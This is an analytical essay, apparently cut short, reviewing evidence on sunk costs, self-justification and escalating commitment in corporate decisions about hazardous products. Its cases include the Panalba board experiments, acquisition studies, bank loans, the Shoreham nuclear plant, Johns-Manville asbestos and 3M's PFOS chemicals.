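Limits on harm could have the same weakness. A company that has promised to withdraw a drug after ten cases of liver failure may think after the eleventh that it has nearly met its own standard. The limit would work better if sales stopped automatically and the company had to make a new decision to resume them.

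Students who had launched the valve mostly continued with or without the rule. They also rated the same bad result almost a point less negatively, on a nine-point scale, than students who had not launched it. This supports self-justification more strongly than the 2006 experiment did. However, Liang did not question the students who were not responsible for the launch until after the bad news, while Biyalogorsky and colleagues had asked everyone for an opinion at the start. Perhaps people defend an opinion once they have given it, whether or not they made the decision. That would fit the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, in which students' views moved slightly towards what they had written even when they had little choice about writing it.

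### Judgements that follow a role

These experiments all concern past commitments. People can also have a stake in a future outcome, and experiments on disputes show that such a stake affects their private judgements even when they have invested nothing.

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment based on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants played one side or the other and read the same testimony. Before negotiating, they privately predicted what a judge would award, and they earned a small bonus for coming close to a real judge's figure. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted about $18,600 more than those playing the driver when they knew their roles before reading the testimony, and about $6,900 more when they learned them afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to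 settle in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for the other pairs.

Since everyone read the same testimony, and a biased prediction could cost them the bonus, the participants probably believed what they predicted. The difference in timing suggests that much of the bias arose as they read. A toxicologist who joins a chemical company and then reads the studies of its main product is like a participant who knew their role from the start. An outside scientist who writes down her conclusions before anyone hires her is better protected from this bias.

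Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested the effect of professional loyalty in a similar way in 2010. Participants estimated the value of a company for sale, and some of them played auditors working for the buyer or the seller. The auditors' valuations favoured their clients. Their private estimates did too, even though they were paid for coming close to the estimates of impartial experts. If the auditors had only been trying to please their clients, they should have dropped the bias once accuracy paid better.

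Comparing public and confidential estimates could separate the models of Akerlof and Dickens and of Bénabou, in which beliefs change, from explanations in which people know the truth and hide it. For the judgements in these two experiments, the comparison favours the models. But the bias came from the participants' roles, and nobody had sunk any money, so neither experiment shows that sunk costs change beliefs.

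Arkes and Hutzel describe an experiment that comes closer to a product decision. In 1997 Lindsley Boiney, Jane Kennedy and Pete Nye asked business students whether to launch a new product on the basis of sales projections from four experts. Some students read that the company had suffered because its staff had been too timid and rejected promising products. These students seem to have wanted to approve the launch and to have adjusted their sales estimates to support it. They might also have thought that a company with a record of rejecting good products should give the next one the benefit of the doubt, which may be sensible.

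### The Panalba boards

A wrong estimate in these experiments costs somebody money, but Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, used a case in which it kills people. He based the case on reports of what the American drug company Upjohn did when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to ban its antibiotic Panalba. He made up some details, including the financial estimates, to leave no doubt about which decision was best for everyone taken together.

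In a role-play set in August 1969, groups of seven acted as Upjohn's board. They read that the company's drug Panalba brought in about $18m a year, 12 per cent of its gross income in the United States, and caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. An impartial scientific panel had unanimously recommended a ban. Other companies sold drugs that worked as well, cost about the same and had no serious side effects. The boards had 45 minutes to choose one of five options. Some also saw Armstrong's estimates of what each option would cost.

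| Option | Loss to stockholders | Loss to customers | Loss to employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the drug and destroy it | $20.0m | $0 | $2.0m | $22.0m |
| Stop production but sell the stock | $13.0m | $13.6m | $1.8m | $28.4m |
| Stop promotion but supply doctors who ask | $12.0m | $16.8m | $1.2m | $30.0m |
| Keep marketing it until the ban | $11.0m | $19.6m | $1.0m | $31.6m |
| Keep marketing it and fight the ban | $4.0m | $33.8m | $0.2m | $38.0m |

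In Armstrong's case, fighting a ban on a drug instead of recalling it saves stockholders $16m and costs customers $33.8m in uncompensated deaths and illnesses. Armstrong described the case to 71 managers, students and academics without giving them a role. Of these, 97 per cent called fighting the ban socially irresponsible, and only 2 per cent said they would have done it as chairman.

Armstrong had management students and executives in ten countries act as company boards, and varied what he told them about their duties. Some boards read that they had a duty only to stockholders, and others that they had to consider everyone who contributed to the company, including customers and employees. In a final version, the board included representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the public. Boards with these wider duties saw the losses to every group, while those with a duty only to stockholders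 saw only the stockholders' losses.

| Directors' duty | Number of boards | Fight the ban | One of the three middle options | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| To stockholders only | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| To all groups, usual directors | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| To all groups, with representatives | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Telling directors to serve only stockholders made no difference, presumably because most boards already assumed this was their job. Yet when Armstrong asked 268 participants beforehand how they would act as managers, 76 per cent said they would consider everyone's interests. After the exercise, participants rated their behaviour as closer to serving stockholders than they had expected, so they were not deceiving themselves about whose interests they had served.

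Armstrong also tested whether directors would choose differently if they saw the harm in figures. Among boards with no stated duty, 30 saw only the losses to stockholders, and 24 also saw the losses to customers and employees. The boards with the fuller figures acted no more responsibly, and if anything slightly less so. Changing the directors' duty was not effective by itself either. Boards acted more responsibly only when they had both a duty to customers and an estimate of customers' losses under each option.

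This result is hard to explain by misjudged danger alone. The directors had a clear estimate of the harm, and it changed their decision only when they thought that harm to customers was their concern. Companies that count only their own costs would behave the same way, as in the earlier example, where correcting the estimate of harm did not change what the firm did.

Self-deception may have played a part. Armstrong noticed that the decision often seemed to bother participants, and that some misinterpreted the information in ways that made the harm look smaller. Others said they were only following their role. He doubted this excuse, since many participants were reluctant to follow the role that required them to look after customers. But he did not report how many people misinterpreted the evidence or ask for private estimates of the deaths, so nobody can tell whether the misinterpretation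 influenced the votes or came afterwards.

The case does include directors committed to the drug. The usual board's vice chairman had been president when Upjohn launched Panalba and still thought it a good product, and two other directors were already inclined to favour it. The board with representatives, which did not include the vice chairman, was about as likely to fight the ban as the usual board was when given the same wide duty, although it chose a recall more often. Replacing the vice chairman therefore seems to have mattered less than changing what the board thought its job was. This is only a rough test, however, because Armstrong replaced several other directors at the same time.

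Nobody could die in Armstrong's exercise, and people may find it easier to be ruthless on behalf of an imaginary company. Upjohn, the real maker of Panalba, obtained an injunction against the FDA and used political pressure to protect the drug. It withdrew Panalba from the American market in March 1970 but kept selling it abroad.

### Recalls and harm already done

Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, ran an experiment with 167 managers at a large medical device company. Managers were less likely to recall a faulty device if a doctor could detect the defect before using it, and more likely to recall it if they understood the root cause.

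In a further experiment with 372 people recruited online, Ball and colleagues investigated why detectable defects led to fewer recalls. Participants thought these defects were less likely to hurt patients, and this belief influenced their decision more than the expected cost of a recall did. In Claims Journal's *Forgoing Recalls, Med Device Firms Sometimes Use Doctors to Screen for Defects* (2018), Ball says that managers appear to trust doctors to screen out defects on the company's behalf.

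The people in this experiment let their estimate of harm affect their choice, unlike Armstrong's boards. A company's beliefs about danger can therefore matter even when a recall is expensive. Managers who rely on doctors to spot cracks are not necessarily deceiving themselves, because a visible crack is safer than a hidden one. But they might overestimate how reliably a busy surgeon will spot it. Relying on doctors would also be a convenient reason for a manager who doesn't want to recall a device.

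Waiting to understand the cause of a defect is harder to defend. An unexplained defect may be more dangerous than one that engineers understand, because they can't tell which devices it will affect. A manager may still hesitate to recall a device when she doesn't know how to repair it, although she could pause sales while engineers investigate.

Past commitment could also make harm seem more acceptable without making it seem less likely. Hamzagic and Krettenauer's *Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect* describes earlier experiments in which people were more willing to drive residents from their homes and bulldoze the land to finish a highway if they had already done so at an earlier stage. People also judged such acts more acceptable when they had already done some of the harm. In another scenario, people were more willing to kill a patient to save five others if the experimenter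 had first asked whether they would paralyse him for the same purpose.

A manager in this position could estimate the number of future victims correctly and still feel that a few more made little moral difference. Someone who asked her only about the probability of harm would find no bias. They would also have to ask how much the harm mattered to her, because in Festinger's theory, deciding that something matters less is another way to reduce dissonance.

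Moral objections can also reduce the influence of past spending. In their own experiment, Hamzagic and Krettenauer found a smaller sunk-cost effect when continuing was dishonest and unfair. In those cases, people who considered morality an important part of their identity also became less likely to continue. These results may be compatible with the highway experiments, because people who have already bulldozed houses have their own conduct to defend, whereas people who have only spent money can stop before they do anything wrong. A company that learns of a danger before its first sale may therefore find it easier to withdraw than one whose product has already injured customers.

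None of these researchers varied how much a company had already spent on a product that injures strangers and then asked people how dangerous they thought the product was. Arkes and Hutzel varied past spending, but the plane in their scenario put only the company's money at risk. The drug in Armstrong's study killed people, but Upjohn had the same history with it in every version. Ball and colleagues measured how much harm people expected, but they varied the defect rather than the investment.

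To test whether a stake changes managers' judgements of risk, an experiment could give them all the same toxicology report and expected profits, and vary only the past spending and whether they had approved the product themselves. It would pay them for accurate, confidential estimates of the number of injuries. Half would give their estimates before deciding whether to keep selling the product and half afterwards, so that researchers could distinguish beliefs that influenced the decision from beliefs adopted to excuse it.

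## Company data on sunk costs and changes of management

No company is likely to allow that experiment, but chance sometimes makes one firm pay more than another for much the same thing. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, used such cases to test whether companies keep businesses longer when they paid more for them. The study is the best evidence that sunk costs affect large corporate decisions, although it examined decisions to sell a business, not to withdraw a dangerous product.

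### Paying more by accident

A simple comparison of expensive and cheap acquisitions would prove little, because a company that pays a high price probably expects a lot from the business. Research on basketball has the same problem. In 1995 Staw and Ha Hoang found that professional teams stuck with players they had picked early in the draft. The teams might have done this because they didn't want to waste an early pick, or because they had thought highly of these players from the start and were slow to change their minds.

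Guenzel avoided this problem by looking at acquisitions whose price changed after both sides had signed a binding agreement. When a company buys another with its own shares, it often promises a fixed number of them. Suppose a buyer whose shares trade at $50 promises two million shares, or $100m. Deals take about three and a half months to close on average. If the buyer's share price rises by 8 per cent in that time, it pays $108m, though it has learned nothing new about the business it is buying and has as much cash as before.

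The buyer's share price might have risen because investors liked the merger, which would again make it hard to separate the effect of the price paid from that of the deal's quality. Guenzel therefore used only movements in the whole stock market, adjusted for how closely the buyer's industry tends to follow it, and subtracted the rise investors would normally expect. These movements were probably close to random, since the size of the buyer, the value of the deal and other characteristics did not predict them.

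The main sample contained 279 American acquisitions that the buyer later sold or spun off, along with similar acquisitions that the buyer kept. Guenzel compared deals from the same year that were exposed to different market movements. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the accidental change in price, a difference of about 1.3 per cent of the buyer's market value, lowered the rate at which buyers later disposed of the business by 8 to 9 per cent. With that reduction, companies that would otherwise sell 50 out of every 1,000 such businesses in a year would sell about 46. By comparison, financial distress in the acquired business's industry raised the rate by almost half.

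A rising market might discourage sales for some other reason, such as better business conditions. In that case, a rise just after the deal closed should have much the same effect as a rise just before. Guenzel tested this by calculating hypothetical price changes from the three months after closing, and found that they did not predict sales. A second placebo test used deals in which the buyer had promised a fixed sum in dollars, so market movements changed the number of shares but not the price. These movements had no detectable effect either, but with only 91 deals, the test could have missed a modest effect.

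Neither test rules out that the higher price changed how buyers ran the business. A company that paid more might, for example, have invested more in the acquired business and made it worth keeping. This explanation is less likely because the result did not change when Guenzel controlled for the buyer's later performance and debt. The effect was also stronger for acquisitions outside the buyer's industry, which tend to be worse deals.

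The effect on timing is modest. Guenzel estimated that buyers whose price had gone up by accident sold the business an average of 87 days later than they otherwise would have, with a median delay of 38 days. Their shares did 3.9 per cent worse than their industry's during the delay, though falling shares may have prompted some of the sales. A few extra months would matter if a product were injuring people every week, but they would not explain why a firm kept selling it for decades. However, the accidental part of the price was small, and the whole price may have a larger effect that this method cannot measure.

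### The CEO who made the deal

Guenzel also recorded whether the chief executive who made each acquisition was still in office when the company sold it. In 57 per cent of cases, a new chief executive had taken over before the sale. The same accidental rise in price reduced the rate of sale by 13 per cent under the original chief executive and by 7 per cent after that person had left the post.

This suggests that part of the effect is specific to the CEO who made the acquisition and ends when she leaves. It agrees with the laboratory experiments in which new managers were somewhat more willing to drop a failing product. Companies do not replace their CEOs at random, and a board that wants a new strategy may both dismiss the CEO and sell her acquisitions. That would make such sales more common in general, but it would not easily explain why a stock market movement from years earlier mattered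 less after she left.

The difference between 13 and 7 per cent is less certain than the main result. The estimate for the original CEOs was clearly significant, while the estimate for new CEOs was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, but this does not prove that the two differ. If the 7 per cent effect is real, some of the attachment remains after a change of CEO, perhaps because other executives or directors remember what the company paid.

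In the reputation model, managers keep bad projects to protect their careers, so young CEOs should have reacted most strongly to a higher price. Guenzel found no sign that they did. The effect was about twice as large at the smallest quarter of companies (16 per cent) as at the largest quarter (8 per cent). Guenzel uses company size as a rough measure of how sophisticated the CEO is, since large companies can hire the best. But small companies may also have weaker boards that let the CEO do as she likes, and these groups contain few CEOs.

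The effect also seems to depend on access to money. The accidental rise reduced sales of businesses by about 13 per cent at companies that could easily raise funds and by 6 per cent at companies that could not. A rich company can afford to keep a business it should have sold, when a poorer one might have to sell. If the same is true of hazardous products, the firms with the most profitable products would be the most able to persist in a mistaken commitment.

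The data can't show what the CEOs believed. Guenzel models a CEO who judges the business correctly but is reluctant to sell it, and more reluctant the more it cost. Suppose her reluctance is worth 5 per cent of the purchase price. After paying $100m, she will sell only if keeping the business would lose more than $5m, and after paying $108m, only if it would lose more than $5.4m. She would make the same decisions if she felt no reluctance but had convinced herself that the business was worth $5m or $5.4m more than it was. Better information would help a CEO who overvalues the business, but a reluctant one needs to know that she can admit a failed purchase without being punished.

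The outcome Guenzel measured is also a poor guide to public safety. A company that sells a chemical plant has ended its own commitment, but the new owner can keep making the chemical. People living downstream might even be worse off if the buyer has less money to pay for the damage.

### Bad loans and new bankers

When a bank doubts that a loan will be repaid, it sets funds aside against the loss (a provision), and it may later write the loan off. Both steps amount to admitting that someone at the bank made a mistake. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so the banks were apparently not just dismissing managers whose bad loans had come to light.

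New managers may have been harsher because they had no loans of their own to defend, but they also had other reasons to be harsh. A new manager can blame her predecessor for losses she reports in her first year, and if she sets aside too much for bad loans, her later results will look better. Regulators or new owners might also have pushed a bank to replace its managers and clean up its accounts at the same time. Guenzel raises a similar doubt about a 1995 study by Michael Weisbach, which found that companies were more likely to sell an acquisition after replacing the CEO who had made it. The new CEO may have had different information or opinions.

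A new manager at a manufacturer would find it harder to be this candid about danger. Writing off a predecessor's loan settles the matter at a known cost, but announcing that a predecessor's product causes cancer may bring lawsuits from everyone who has ever used it, which the new manager would have to handle. She has no past decision to justify, but she has nearly as much to lose as the person she replaced.

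A bank can try to stop lenders from defending their own loans by monitoring them more closely or moving a troubled loan to someone else. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, studied commercial lending decisions and found that both measures reduced escalation. However, some lenders resisted downgrading the risk of their borrowers. A lender has a reason to leave a rating unchanged if lowering it would bring closer supervision or take the client away from her. The measures would then miss some troubled loans because lenders hadn't downgraded them.

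It isn't clear whether those lenders saw the risk and hid it or failed to see it. Someone who has worked with a borrower for years may sincerely think that a bad quarter means little.

A firm that makes hazardous products could run into the same trouble. If it took a product away from its manager as soon as she reported serious harm, that would prevent her from defending the product for years but give her a reason to describe injuries as minor. The firm could reduce this risk by having someone else classify the injuries, or by rotating managers on a fixed schedule so that nobody could avoid a review by keeping quiet.

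Escalation may also depend on how close a lender is to the borrower. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans*, a study of small Texas banks between 1994 and 2002, reports that banks in smaller counties escalated more than banks in larger ones, even after allowing for psychological and social influences. Bankers in a small county may know their borrowers personally, but they may also be protecting themselves, because a bankruptcy could hurt their other customers. Managers of a factory that employs half a town are in much the same position. Keeping it open helps people they know, while the people its product harms may live far away.

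### Mortgage managers' own homes

None of these studies separates a sincere mistake from concealment. Cheng, Raina and Xiong came closer in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), which Bénabou cites in support of his model. They checked whether managers who turned mortgages into securities had kept their own money out of the American housing bubble.

Cheng and colleagues took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a January 2006 industry conference and traced their homes through public records. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who followed large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and also received large bonuses. The lawyers matched the managers in age and place of work.

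| Average per 100 homeowners per year | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an extra or more expensive home, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2007–2008 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

During the boom, the managers bought more than either of the other groups but did not sell more. The gap with the analysts was largest in 2005, when it was clearly significant. It was wider in southern California than around New York, where prices rose and fell less. By the end of 2010, buying and selling had lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points and the analysts' by 2.0, compared with keeping the homes they had owned at the start of 2000.

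Bénabou describes the managers as slower to sell when prices fell, but they sold somewhat more homes than the other groups in 2007 and 2008. Cheng and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from managers who had lost their jobs. People who expected the crash would have had a reason to sell even if they kept their jobs, and would have done better to sell before 2007.

Bonuses are the main alternative explanation for the purchases. The managers' average income rose by 37 per cent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 per cent for the analysts, and people who get a large raise often buy a better house. But a manager who foresaw the crash should also have foreseen that her income would fall. Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the managers bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes than the analysts and lawyers did. The managers also did not leave more of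 the risk with their lenders, since the typical mortgage covered about 80 per cent of the price in every group.

The managers who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than the managers who bought the securities, by about 6 percentage points. Staff at the firms whose shares fell furthest also did worse than staff at the firms that performed best. If the sellers had known they were passing on bad investments, one would expect the opposite. Both results fit Bénabou's model, but they would also appear if the most reckless firms had hired the most optimistic people.

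In an April 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported that property lawyers had done better with their homes than the securitisation managers had. The published article does not include this group. If the result is right, people who understood the housing market could have been more careful than the managers were, although the lawyers may have been better at buying houses for other reasons.

Insiders' private choices are good evidence only about dangers that they would share. Cheng and colleagues mention emails from lawsuits in which people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage. A manager could have held that opinion of loans to poor borrowers and still expected her own house in the suburbs to gain value. Likewise, a chemist who keeps his company's product under the kitchen sink probably thinks it is safe in a kitchen, but he may know that it is poisoning the workers who make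 it.

Cheng and colleagues also could not see the managers' other investments, and some managers may have used those to bet against housing. The results are averages, so a minority could have understood exactly what was happening. In a firm that makes a dangerous product, such a minority might include the only people who had read the toxicology reports.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Because it is hard to see from large datasets how a commitment grows over the years inside a single company, Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. When the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in 1966, it expected to spend $75m. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5bn. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled in that time, so the real cost was about 17 times the original estimate. LILCO abandoned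 the plant before it began operating.

According to Ross and Staw, Shoreham supports a model in which different forces keep a project going at different times. Expected returns matter most at the beginning. As results get worse, psychological and social forces take over, and organisational forces become important last. PMI's *Project selection and termination*, an article for project managers, describes these categories. Project forces include the available alternatives and the cost of closing down. Psychological forces include optimism, self-justification and the sunk-cost effect, while social forces include the need to justify a decision to other people and the expectation that leaders will persist. Organisational forces come from the institution's structure and politics.

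LILCO could have had rational reasons to start building. In News 12's *power of the people*, Patrick Halpin, a former head of the county government, recalls that people in the 1960s were not worried about a nuclear catastrophe. Later, many people besides LILCO's managers had an interest in finishing the plant. South Shore Press' *Cautionary Tale of Long Island’s Last Big Power Project* reports that construction unions gained years of work and the local school district gained tax revenue. It also says that regulators demanded numerous design changes after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and that crews tore out and rebuilt finished work.

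A large overrun can build up even if managers ignore sunk costs. Suppose a finished plant will be worth $2bn, and engineers say finishing it will take another $1bn. The company should go ahead. If the money runs out and the engineers again say they need $1bn, the company should go ahead again, provided it believes them. After five rounds it has spent $5bn on a plant worth $2bn. The mistake is to keep trusting the forecasts, and self-justification is only one possible reason for doing so. Engineers may also have given low figures so the project wouldn't be cancelled.

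Ross and Staw used Shoreham both to support the earlier model and to develop new theory about how escalation ends. A single case is more convincing as a source of new theory than as support for an existing model, particularly when researchers choose it because the escalation was so extreme. The case also gives little help in deciding whether LILCO's managers were right to think the plant safe or its opponents were right to fear it, because the plant never supplied power as intended.

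LILCO gave up its plant under a settlement, not because its managers changed their minds. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that the company had fought citizens and governments for more than two decades for the right to build and run the plant, and was left with one "all dressed up with no place to go". LILCO agreed to hand it over to a public body, the Long Island Power Authority, which would close it. Two months later, on 21 April 1989, federal regulators licensed the plant to run at full power. New York's courts rejected a series of challenges to the settlement, in a case that Leagle reproduces.

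The state had given the authority the power to take over LILCO by force. 27east's *A Disturbing History*, a column by someone who wrote a book about the company, argues that this threat persuaded LILCO to give up the plant for $1. Continuing had become dangerous for the company itself, so LILCO's managers could have decided to abandon the plant while still believing it was safe, just as managers in the earlier example would stop once their firm was liable for all the harm.

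The public bore much of the cost instead. When the authority later took over LILCO, its customers took on Shoreham's billions of dollars of debt. The Long Island Press (2011) reported that this let the company's shareholders and bondholders "off the hook". More than 20 years after the settlement, Suffolk County residents were still paying an extra 2.5 per cent on their utility bills because the county had overtaxed the plant.

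## What insiders believed at makers of asbestos, PFAS, cigarettes and the Ford Pinto

Unlike the Shoreham plant, asbestos, PFAS chemicals, cigarettes and the Ford Pinto went into wide use and injured people. Lawsuits later made many of their makers' internal documents public, and a few people who worked for these companies have described what they thought at the time.

Insiders varied widely in what they knew and believed. Cigarette company leaders concealed a danger they understood. At 3M, which made PFAS, some employees hid evidence that a chemical was harmful, which is partly why at least one of their colleagues sincerely believed it was harmless. Ford's recall coordinator drove a Pinto himself. There is little sign in any of the four cases that money already spent kept the product on sale.

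### Asbestos at Johns-Manville

Johns-Manville had a lot at stake in asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire. The company dominated many of the American markets for it. According to Calhoun and Hiller's *Coping with Insidious Injuries*, it ran a huge mine in Quebec, had annual sales of about $40m by 1925, and by 1934 made 1,400 products, most of which contained asbestos.

Doctors recognised asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that makes breathing difficult, long before they had proof that asbestos causes cancer. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon after 1918, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran an editorial about the disease in 1928. In 1935 two doctors described a man with both asbestosis and lung cancer, but few people took notice. In 1949 a British report found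 lung cancer in 13.2 per cent of post-mortems on people with asbestosis, compared with 1.3 per cent for silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a lecture on the causes of cancer, dates the proof to 1955, when Richard Doll found that heavily exposed factory workers had ten times the normal death rate from lung cancer. An executive in 1940 could honestly doubt that asbestos caused cancer, but he had much less excuse for doubting that it scarred lungs.

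Manville's senior executives did not want people to hear about the lung scarring caused by asbestos. In 1935 the company's general counsel, Vandiver Brown, wrote to Sumner Simpson, the president of a rival firm, that asbestosis should receive "the minimum of publicity". Executives repeatedly kept unfavourable findings out of the industry's trade journal. In 1936 Simpson proposed that the companies pay for research together and decide afterwards whether to publish it. He thought it would be good to share the results with doctors, provided the results "would not injure our companies". The agreement that followed with the Saranac Laboratories in New York State gave the companies the right to approve any manuscript.

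Festinger's theory predicts that people protecting a comfortable belief will avoid evidence that might upset it. These executives paid for evidence and controlled who else could read it, which looks more like managing a known danger. They may still have hoped for, or even expected, favourable results, since the research was partly meant to answer unfavourable studies and defend against compensation claims. But they would have had little need for a veto if they had been sure of the results.

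The executives also discounted what they read, arguing that British findings did not apply to American plants and that the workers who fell ill were unusually susceptible. They could have sincerely believed both arguments, but the one about Britain was weak because early American studies, including some that Manville had sponsored, also linked asbestos to lung disease.

PRovoke Media's *Manville Trust* (1990) reports that a company study in 1949 found lung changes in 534 employees, most of those examined. Calhoun and Hiller describe how Manville withheld signs of disease from the affected workers, and cite evidence that it was still not warning employees about dust in the 1960s. Mokhiber's *Asbestos* (1987) describes testimony from 1976 in which Manville's medical director said that the company had weighed warning labels against the sales it might lose. People who thought the product was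 harmless could have rejected a label as inaccurate without considering sales.

Bill Sells, a former Manville executive, published an article in 1994 called "What Asbestos Taught Me About Managing Risk". Kay (2001) summarises it as an account of how an ethos of denial and secrecy harmed workers and customers and eventually damaged the company. Secrecy implies that managers knew there was something to hide, whereas managers in denial had persuaded themselves that there was little danger. The letters from the 1930s are evidence of secrecy among a few senior men. Managers who joined later and heard only the company's version could have been in denial without lying to anyone. Even the outside doctor for one Manville plant was reportedly unaware until 1972 that it used asbestos.

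In 1964 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published research that clearly established the danger of asbestos, and Manville began putting health warnings on its asbestos products. It kept selling them, and its total sales did not peak until 1979. Managers may have thought warnings and dust controls made the products safe enough, but they could no longer think asbestos was harmless. Profits therefore explain the company's conduct after 1964 much better than self-deception does.

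The courts did more than the scientific evidence to end the asbestos business. In 1973 an appeals court held for the first time that asbestos manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn users about foreseeable dangers. Manville faced 159 new lawsuits in 1976 and 792 in 1978, and its insurers refused to renew their policies. Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while still profitable, to protect itself from the claims. Its use of asbestos began to fall quickly only in the mid-1980s.

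### 3M and the chemist who believed it

PFAS are a large group of man-made chemicals, often called "forever chemicals" because they last a long time in the environment. 3M used one of them, PFOS, in firefighting foam. It also made Scotchgard, a stain repellent, and Scotchban, a coating for food packaging, using chemicals that turn into PFOS in the body. From 1951 to 2000, the company's total output of PFOS and these related chemicals came to 100 million pounds or more.

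In the late 1970s, 3M scientists found that PFOS could kill monkeys within weeks, Sharon Lerner reported in ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024). The daily dose was 4.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram person, that would be 315 milligrams, about as much as the aspirin in a standard tablet. Nobody absorbs nearly that much from carpets and food wrappers, so the study did not show that Scotchgard was dangerous to customers. But a 1979 internal report called PFOS "certainly more toxic than anticipated" and recommended longer studies.

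That year, 3M executives consulted the toxicologist Harold Hodge and told him that PFOS had killed laboratory animals and caused liver abnormalities in factory workers. Hodge warned that the company could have a serious problem if the chemicals were widespread in people at high levels and stayed in the body for a long time. The official notes of the meeting left out his warning.

3M already had evidence that PFOS was widespread. Two academic scientists, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, had found a fluorochemical in human blood in the 1970s and asked 3M whether Scotchgard was the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M scientist, identified the chemical as PFOS but later told a colleague that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit it.

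That colleague was Kris Hansen, who had been a chemist at 3M for about a year in 1997. Her boss, Jim Johnson, told her that an outside laboratory had found a contaminant in blood from the American Red Cross, and asked her to check whether the laboratory had made a mistake. She found PFOS in every sample she tested. Her managers suggested that her instruments, syringes or test tubes were contaminated, and had her repeat the tests at the company that made the instruments. Hansen then looked for blood that should not contain the chemical. Some samples from rural China had none, and neither did blood collected before 3M created PFOS, a pattern that faulty equipment could not have produced.

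Scientists should be suspicious of startling results, so the managers' doubts prove little by themselves. But Johnson told Lerner that he had found PFOS in the general public's blood in the late 1970s and had not been surprised. Johnson's boss, Dale Bacon, who suggested to Hansen that she had made a mistake, later testified that he had heard about Taves and Guy's discovery by the 1980s. When Hansen told Bacon what she had learned from Newmark, he asked her to type up her notes but, as she remembers it, not to email them, apparently because he was wary of how the information would spread.

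In early 1999 Hansen presented her results to the chief executive and other senior managers. She remembers them asking who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed. Afterwards, Bacon told her to do only experiments a supervisor requested and not to ask what the results meant.

Hansen nevertheless believed that PFOS was harmless at the levels she was finding. 3M's medical director said that the company had studied its factory workers and found no effects, so people with less of the chemical in their blood should be safe too. This argument is reasonable but limited, because the health of adult workers does not show what a chemical does to infants, and Hansen had learned that mother rats passed PFOS to their pups. The claim of no effects also conflicts with what 3M executives had told Hodge about liver abnormalities. Hansen did not know about that conversation, and she specialized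 in detecting chemicals, not in studying their effects on people.

Her later behaviour is harder to explain by a lack of information. After leaving the environmental laboratory, she avoided the subject for 19 years, skipped articles about it, and repeatedly told her husband and herself that the chemicals were safe. In 2021 a former professor sent her a television segment about PFAS, and she replied that it had many inaccuracies. He asked what they were, and she did not know what to say. She then looked up the health effects of PFOS for the first time and found dozens of studies linking it to problems with hormones, fertility, the liver and the thyroid.

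Hansen had little legal reason to avoid those articles, so her avoidance is better evidence of psychological self-protection than an executive's would be. Her salary helped to support a family of five, and her father had been one of 3M's star engineers. But she had not invented or approved PFOS, and her work had helped to expose it, so she had no earlier decision in its favour to justify. She resembles the frightened workers in Akerlof and Dickens's model, who choose a comforting belief because they have to keep working in the same job.

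After Lerner suggested that Hansen might not have wanted to know the truth, Hansen told her that knowing it "almost would have been too much to bear at the time". The remark fits dissonance theory very well, but Hansen may have been either recognising her own motive or accepting Lerner's plausible explanation for something she found hard to understand.

Johnson is harder to classify. He told Lerner that he understood "within 20 minutes" of seeing the structure of PFOS that it would not break down in nature, and that he later found it accumulating in the livers of rats. He objected to putting fluorochemicals in toothpaste and diapers, and says he tried to persuade several executives to stop making PFOS. But he also kept quiet to protect the company from liability, calling himself a "loyal soldier". He says he didn't think at the time that PFOS caused significant health problems. If that is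 true, he hid contamination that he considered distasteful and bad for the company, but sincerely believed was not very dangerous, and so underestimated its harm.

Some of 3M's public claims are harder to excuse this way. Salvidge and Hosea (2025) report that the company told customers its firefighting foams were harmless and biodegradable when it knew they contained extremely persistent toxic substances. A manager might have misjudged whether a small dose was toxic, but whether the foam would break down was a simpler question, and Johnson says he had answered it.

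Johnson eventually found an indirect way to make 3M address the contamination. When he hired the outside laboratory to test workers' blood, he knew it would also test samples from the public and find PFOS in them. He then gave Hansen the job of documenting the contamination and took early retirement. In May 1998 3M told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it had measured PFOS in blood from around the country, but did not mention the animal studies from the 1970s.

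In May 2000, under pressure from the EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making all its PFOS-related chemicals. One executive called the discovery of PFOS in blood banks a "complete surprise". The company already knew about it, though he may not have. The medical director said that it was not a health issue and would not become one. Like the owners of Shoreham, 3M gave up its product without conceding that it was unsafe. It replaced PFOS with PFBS, which ProPublica describes as another forever chemical that accumulates in people.

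### Cigarettes and knowing deceit

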